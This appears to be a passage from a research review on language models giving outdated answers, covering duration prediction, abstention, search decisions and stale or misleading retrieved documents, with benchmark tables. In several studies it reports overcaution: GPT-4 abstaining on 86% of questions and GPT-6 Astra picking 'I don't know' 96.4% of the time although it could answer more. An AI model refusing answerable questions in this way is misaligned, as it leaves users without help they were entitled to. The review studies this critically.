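Language models may also repeat an older fact even though they have learned the newer one, because their training text covers many years. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested this with 8,746 changes in who held a position, such as head of state or chief executive. They compared the probabilities that four small open models gave to the old and new names, with and without a date in the question. In 4.1% to 10.3% of the cases where a model could produce the newer name, it preferred the older name without a date and the newer name with one. Putting a short date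 at the start of the prompt recovered the newer name in 61–81% of these conflicts.

Hossain and colleagues warn that their rates don't estimate how often users would encounter the problem. They also trained a detector to find the conflicts automatically, but its AUROC was only 0.47 to 0.66, too low for a system to rely on it to decide which answers to correct.

Outdated answers often seem to have expired before the model's cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues looked at facts that changed after a model's cutoff and sorted the wrong answers that named a previous holder. Across six models, 454 of these answers had already expired by the cutoff, and 396 were still true then. A rule that assumes the answer was true when training ended therefore starts from the wrong date for more than half of them.

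Newer and larger models also default to older facts. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models which province various places belong to. At least 20 of the models contained information about the reform, but 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers to plain questions about old addresses. When the question began with "as of" and a recent date, six of the 20 always gave the new province alone.

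Some of these questions named districts that the reform had abolished, so a model could reasonably have taken them to be about the old map. That doesn't explain all the errors. When Phan and Nguyen asked about current ward names that had also existed before the reform, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of them, although Claude Opus 5.5 almost never did.

Predicted duration would help little with such an answer. Provinces rarely change, so a sensible prediction would be long, and a model that has learned about the reform has a short misalignment period. Both would be reasons to keep confidence high, even though the answer expired before training ended.

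### GPT-4's warnings

In May 2023, Zhang and Choi also tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on the same questions. They counted it as abstaining on 86% of them, including 95% of the questions whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021 and 79% of those whose answers hadn't. They concluded that GPT-4 abstained too often. Using its abstentions to tell the two groups apart gives an AUROC of about 0.58, not much better than guessing.

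Zhang and Choi argue for predicting durations on the grounds that users learn little from a warning that appears on nearly every answer. GPT-4 didn't indicate how often an answer was likely to change, whereas a duration estimate gives users a reason for doubt. Someone who sees "this usually changes every year" can judge whether to check. The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it with users, and an estimate that is wrong by several years could mislead them.

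The test also made abstention more likely and defined it broadly. The prompt gave GPT-4 a knowledge cutoff of September 2021 and a current date of 12 May 2023. Zhang and Choi counted a response as an abstention if it mentioned the cutoff or real-time information, even if it also answered the question, so many of the abstentions may have been answers with a warning attached. In one of their examples, ChatGPT warns that its information may be old but still correctly names Joe Biden as president.

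The two groups of questions also don't fit GPT-4, because they are based on whether an answer changed between 2018 and 2021, while GPT-4's answers could have become outdated between September 2021 and May 2023. Some answers that were stable in the first period will have changed in the second, and a warning about those would have been justified.

In later tests, models made the opposite mistake and often answered questions they should have declined. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on such questions, including ones whose answers had changed since the models' cutoffs. When the models abstained, they were usually right to. On the questions with changed answers, models that were more accurate in general tended to be worse at abstaining.

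Models can still be extremely cautious, however. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,800 multiple-choice questions about financial facts from January to September 2026. With "I don't know" as an option, GPT-6 Astra chose it 96.4% of the time, and 98.4% of its remaining answers were correct. When it had to pick one of the four answers, it got 53.8% right. If it guessed at random on the questions it couldn't answer, it could answer about 38% of the total, yet it answered fewer than 4% when "I don't know" was available. GPT-5.6 Terra was less cautious, choosing "I don't know" 63.7% of the time, but only 52.2% of its remaining answers were correct. The questions cover new facts rather than old ones that changed, so they measure caution about recent events and not the ability to recognise an expired answer.

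## Can predicted duration tell a model when to search?

Lowering confidence in an outdated answer doesn't give the user a better one. The system has to look up a better answer, and a predicted duration could help it decide when to search. Searching for every answer is slow and costs money, and a bad document can lead the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

### Two experiments from 2023

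Zhang and Choi tried this on the same 322 questions. Their first experiment combined T5, which answers from memory, with DPR, which searched a 2021 copy of Wikipedia. T5 answered every question first. The duration classifier then estimated the chance that T5's answer had changed in the three years since training. If that chance was at least 50%, the system used DPR's answer instead.

| System | Accuracy (%) | Questions answered from 2021 Wikipedia (%) |
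|---|---|---|
| T5 alone | 17.4 | 0 |
| DPR with 2018 Wikipedia | 17.1 | 0 |
| DPR with 2021 Wikipedia | 19.6 | 100 |
| T5, or DPR if the answer has probably changed | 20.5 | 45.7 |
| DPR choosing between 2018 and 2021 Wikipedia | 19.3 | 45.0 |

The combined system was slightly more accurate than always searching, and it searched for fewer than half of the questions. But the difference in accuracy is about three questions out of 322, which could easily be luck. Search also helped little on this test, since DPR with the 2021 Wikipedia answered only about seven more questions correctly than T5 did from memory. Searching for a random 45.7% of the questions would have given an expected accuracy of about 18.4%. Choosing them by duration instead gained about seven correct answers, which is encouraging but a small gain on a small test.

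In the second experiment, DPR answered each question twice, once from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and once from a 2021 copy. Zhang and Choi adjusted the confidence of both answers as before, but measured the gap from the date of the documents, so it was three years for the 2018 copy and zero for the 2021 copy. The system then gave the answer with the higher adjusted confidence. Its accuracy was 19.3%, compared with 19.6% for always using the 2021 copy.

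The system had to search both copies every time, so this saved no work. Zhang and Choi meant the setup to stand in for collections of news and web pages, where an old page may be more relevant than a recent one. But two copies of the same encyclopedia are a poor test of that, and always choosing the newer copy worked just as well.

*Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) illustrates the trade-off better, with a worked example about a patient's medical record. It gives each stored fact a freshness score:

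$$\text{freshness} = e^{-(a/\tau)^{\kappa}}$$

Here $a$ is the fact's age, $\tau$ is its shelf life, and $\kappa$ sets whether the risk of expiry rises or falls with age. The system scores each fact by multiplying its freshness by how closely it matches the question. When a doctor asks for the patient's current status, the current and previous treatments match equally well, at 0.8, and both have a shelf life of 98 days. The current treatment is ten days old and scores 0.72, while the previous one is 130 days old and scores 0.22. A genetic test result is 160 days old, but its shelf life is over ten years, so its freshness is still 0.95. Ranking the facts by date alone would put the test result below the previous treatment.

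### Mutable or evergreen?

A simpler method is to ask only whether a question's answer can change. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) built the EverGreenQA dataset to train and test systems for this task. It contains 4,757 questions in seven languages, mostly real queries to a chat assistant. Linguists labelled each question as mutable or evergreen.

Pletenev and colleagues trained a small classifier on 3,487 of the questions and tested it on the rest. Its weighted F1 was 0.906 out of 1, compared with 0.807 for GPT-4.1 and 0.875 for Llama 3.1 70B, the best of the 12 models they prompted. The classifier had an advantage, because the prompted models saw only ten examples each. One of its mistakes was to label a question about which films Simu Liu has acted in as evergreen. Labelling that question correctly requires knowing that he is alive and still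 working.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o 400 of the questions and recorded when it searched the web. They compared its searches with the linguists' labels, the classifier's predictions and several uncertainty scores. Both measures of mutability had a correlation of at least 0.66 with the searches, while no uncertainty score exceeded 0.36. GPT-4o therefore tended to search when an answer could change. But the uncertainty scores came from open models such as Llama and Qwen, so the comparison can't show whether GPT-4o's own uncertainty also affected when it searched.

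Unlike a duration, a yes-or-no label such as the MULAN probe's can't be compared with the misalignment period. A model that finished training last month can usually name the prime minister from memory, but labeling the fact "mutable" would still trigger a search.

*How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) replaced the two labels with twelve, ranging from "within an hour" to "never". Its dataset, RecencyQA, has 4,031 questions and records whether each answer's rate of change depends on circumstances, as it does for 1,121 of them. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games but then stays the same for years, so a single predicted duration would be wrong for one of those periods.

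The finer labels are harder to predict. Without examples in the prompt, the best of six models chose the exact class only 40% of the time, although another model was within one class 76% of the time. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, assigned the labels by classifying every question 13 times. Piryani and colleagues checked a sample against human judgments and found that the recency labels were 76% accurate.

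### A rate of change and a probe

The most detailed test of when to check an answer comes from Elbadry and colleagues, who compared a simple calculation from a fact's history with a signal inside the model. Their questions concern heads of government, sports coaches, company chairs and owners. Wikidata records when each of these changed, so they could count how often a fact had changed before a model's cutoff and estimate the chance of another change since:

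$$s = 1 - e^{-\rho m}$$

Here $\rho$ is the number of changes per year and $m$ is the time from the model's cutoff to the date in the question. Suppose a post has changed hands once every four years on average, so $\rho = 0.25$. After three years:

$$s = 1 - e^{-0.25 \times 3} = 1 - e^{-0.75} \approx 0.53$$

The chance that the answer is outdated is therefore about 53%. With a fixed duration of four years, Zhang and Choi's rule would leave confidence unchanged, because only three years have passed. The constant-rate formula gives a more sensible warning because it allows for a change at any time. It also needs no start date, but like the decay curve in *Chronofy*, it works poorly for posts with fixed terms.

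The alternative was to read the signal of change from the model's activations as it begins its answer. Elbadry and colleagues trained a linear probe to do this for each of six models, then tested each probe on facts left out of its training. They used only questions about years after the cutoff, because otherwise the probe could have relied on the year in the question.

On the 92% of questions where the fact had changed at least once before the cutoff, the constant-rate baseline had an average AUROC of 0.709 and the probe 0.905. On the other 8%, the baseline was no better than guessing, at 0.500, because it assigns a rate of zero to any fact with no recorded changes. The probe scored 0.777 on these. Methods that measure confidence, consistency or correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.56 on the full test, so even a crude count of past changes was more useful.

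But the baseline may have been at a disadvantage. The paper's main definition counts a fact as changed if the answer at the cutoff differs from the answer in April 2026, whatever year the question asks about. The baseline counts time only up to the year in the question. An appendix describes a label that does depend on that year, and using it would make the comparison fairer.

The probe may use a model's activations to detect changes that happened after the model's training by recognising kinds of facts that change often. To test this, Elbadry and colleagues gave identical questions to pairs of models with different cutoffs, choosing facts that had changed between the two dates. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score at least 97.5% of the time, so the wording of the question can't be the whole explanation. They acknowledge that this doesn't identify what in training produces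 the signal. The probe also worked better on facts that often appear alongside dates in a large collection of training text, with an AUROC of 0.945 for the most frequent quarter and 0.782 for the least frequent.

They then simulated a system that can check only 20% of its answers. The table shows the percentage of outdated facts each method found.

| Method for choosing what to check | All questions | Facts with no earlier change |
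|---|---|---|
| Random | 20 | 20 |
| Entropy of the answer's first token | 45 | 44 |
| Constant-rate baseline | 49 | 20 |
| Probe | 63 | 48 |

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words. Using entropy to choose what to check found more than twice as many outdated facts as random checking, so uncertainty has some use here despite its poor AUROC. Checking the probe's choices raised overall accuracy to 76.5%, compared with 73.0% for entropy. These accuracies are optimistic because the simulation supplied the correct answer whenever the system checked, while a real search sometimes fails.

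The probe has been tested only on models with up to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. Training it requires labelled examples of facts that changed after the cutoff, and using it requires access to the model's activations, which companies usually don't offer to outside developers. When Elbadry and colleagues trained probes on 17 kinds of relation and tested them on an eighteenth, the average AUROC was 0.821, so the method works on new kinds of facts, but less accurately.

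The constant-rate baseline also does not show how well Zhang and Choi's method would have done, because it uses a fact's recorded history, whereas their predictor estimates duration from the wording of the question and answer. Their predictor can therefore be used when nobody has recorded a history, but its estimates could be better or worse than the baseline's. Elbadry and colleagues cite the 2023 paper but do not test its predictor.

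### When deployed models search

Many chatbots can now decide for themselves when to search the web. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,000 user prompts to four models. They used language models to score the responses for factuality and other qualities on a scale up to 5. When a model had searched, they also reran the prompt with search turned off and scored the new response.

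| Model | Prompts searched (of 1,000) | Factuality without search | Factuality with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 2.81 | 3.50 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 2.50 | 3.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.30 | 3.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

The models' search rates differed by a factor of six, so they can't all reflect the same need for current information. Search improved the scores of three models. Claude, which searched most often, gave more complete answers with search, but its factuality and relevance scores fell slightly. The prompts were general requests rather than questions about changing facts, so some of the searches may have been unrelated to outdated knowledge. The scores are also rough, since the automatic judges came within one point of human ratings only 67–77% of the time.

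Part of the difference in how often the models search comes from the developers' instructions. When Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478. That was still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat made with the same instructions, so training matters too.

Some models seem to rely partly on time cues when deciding whether to search. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested older, mostly small models on 200 questions about recent news and 200 about widely known facts. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for over 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the others. Time cues may partly explain this apparently near-ideal result, since 58% of the news questions contained one, such as a year or the word "recent", compared with one of the 200 others.

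Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored each model from −1 to 1, rewarding it for searching and answering correctly, and penalising it for failing to search when it needed to. On news questions without a time cue, the two models' scores fell from about 0.84 to about 0.57. The drop matters for outdated facts because people often ask about them without a time word, as in "Who coaches Paris Saint-Germain?" A duration estimate could supply the missing cue, although the study didn't test such questions.

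Mistral Small searched for only 20% of the news questions, even though it was right in 38 of the 39 cases where it did. In many of the others, it chose "not enough information" instead of using the search tool, which could have helped.

### Why the newest document can be wrong

A model that always searched would still have to choose between documents that disagree. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, using a set of tests called TREK. They collected 144 difficult questions about fast-changing facts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% correctly without search and 70.1% with it, the highest score of the 13 models tested. These results describe systems from earlier in 2026, and newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, have since appeared.

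To find out why the systems failed, Hu and colleagues first checked whether the search had found the necessary evidence. They then asked the model again with only the correct documents and, if it succeeded, once more with the other documents put back. A model that failed only when the other documents were present had been distracted by them. Distraction was the main cause of failure for the two leading models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often retrieved everything they needed and still gave the wrong answer.

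Choosing the newest document seems like an obvious remedy. It would have worked on two earlier benchmarks, because nearly all of their misleading documents were older than the correct one. Hu and colleagues therefore built a harder test, with misleading documents of several kinds. One of their examples concerns who has won the most Album of the Year awards:

- An outdated page gives two people tied on four wins, which was true before February 2024.
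- A page from 2026 names Taylor Swift, who has the most wins among artists. It is current but answers a narrower question.
- An unreliable site republishes the old tie in 2026 with a new date.
- Another unreliable page from 2026 invents a record holder with six wins.

Choosing the newest document avoids only the first of these. The table shows how GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell as the researchers added other kinds of misleading documents while keeping the total text length roughly the same.

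| Documents supplied with the correct evidence | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 70.8 |
| Outdated | 64.6 |
| Outdated and off-target | 55.6 |
| Also republished and invented, with web addresses shown | 43.1 |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0 |

Outdated pages alone lowered accuracy by about six points, so a perfect duration predictor could have recovered only a small part of the total loss. It might flag the two-way tie as probably expired, but it wouldn't detect that Taylor Swift is the answer to a different question. Asking GPT-5.4-mini to filter the documents before answering raised its accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6% when web addresses were visible, but accuracy fell slightly with the merely outdated and off-target pages.

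Outdated documents can do more damage when a model already knows the right answer. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed in medicine, law, software or platform policy. They found questions that a model answered correctly without documents, then gave it one genuine but outdated document. In medicine, this made Llama-3.1-8B change 30% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and Qwen2.5-7B 37%. Telling the models to follow the document raised those figures to 66% and 75%. This is a reason not to search by default, because a search may return an old page that leads the model to change an answer that is still current.

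Giving more weight to recent documents reduced these errors by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could give the outdated document more weight.

A model also can't tell from a publication date when the advice stopped applying. For 50 of the changes, Ahmed and colleagues varied only the date on which the model had to answer, keeping the old document the same, so that the advice was valid on one date and obsolete on the other. Dates alone made little difference to the models' answers. When the prompt also gave the date the advice expired, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. The smaller models improved less.

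That result suggests a use for predicted durations besides deciding when to search. Few web pages have an official expiry date, but a duration model could estimate one for the system to attach to each document. Ahmed and colleagues took their expiry dates from official sources, however, and a model that follows stated dates almost perfectly would probably also follow a badly predicted one and discard a document that was still correct.
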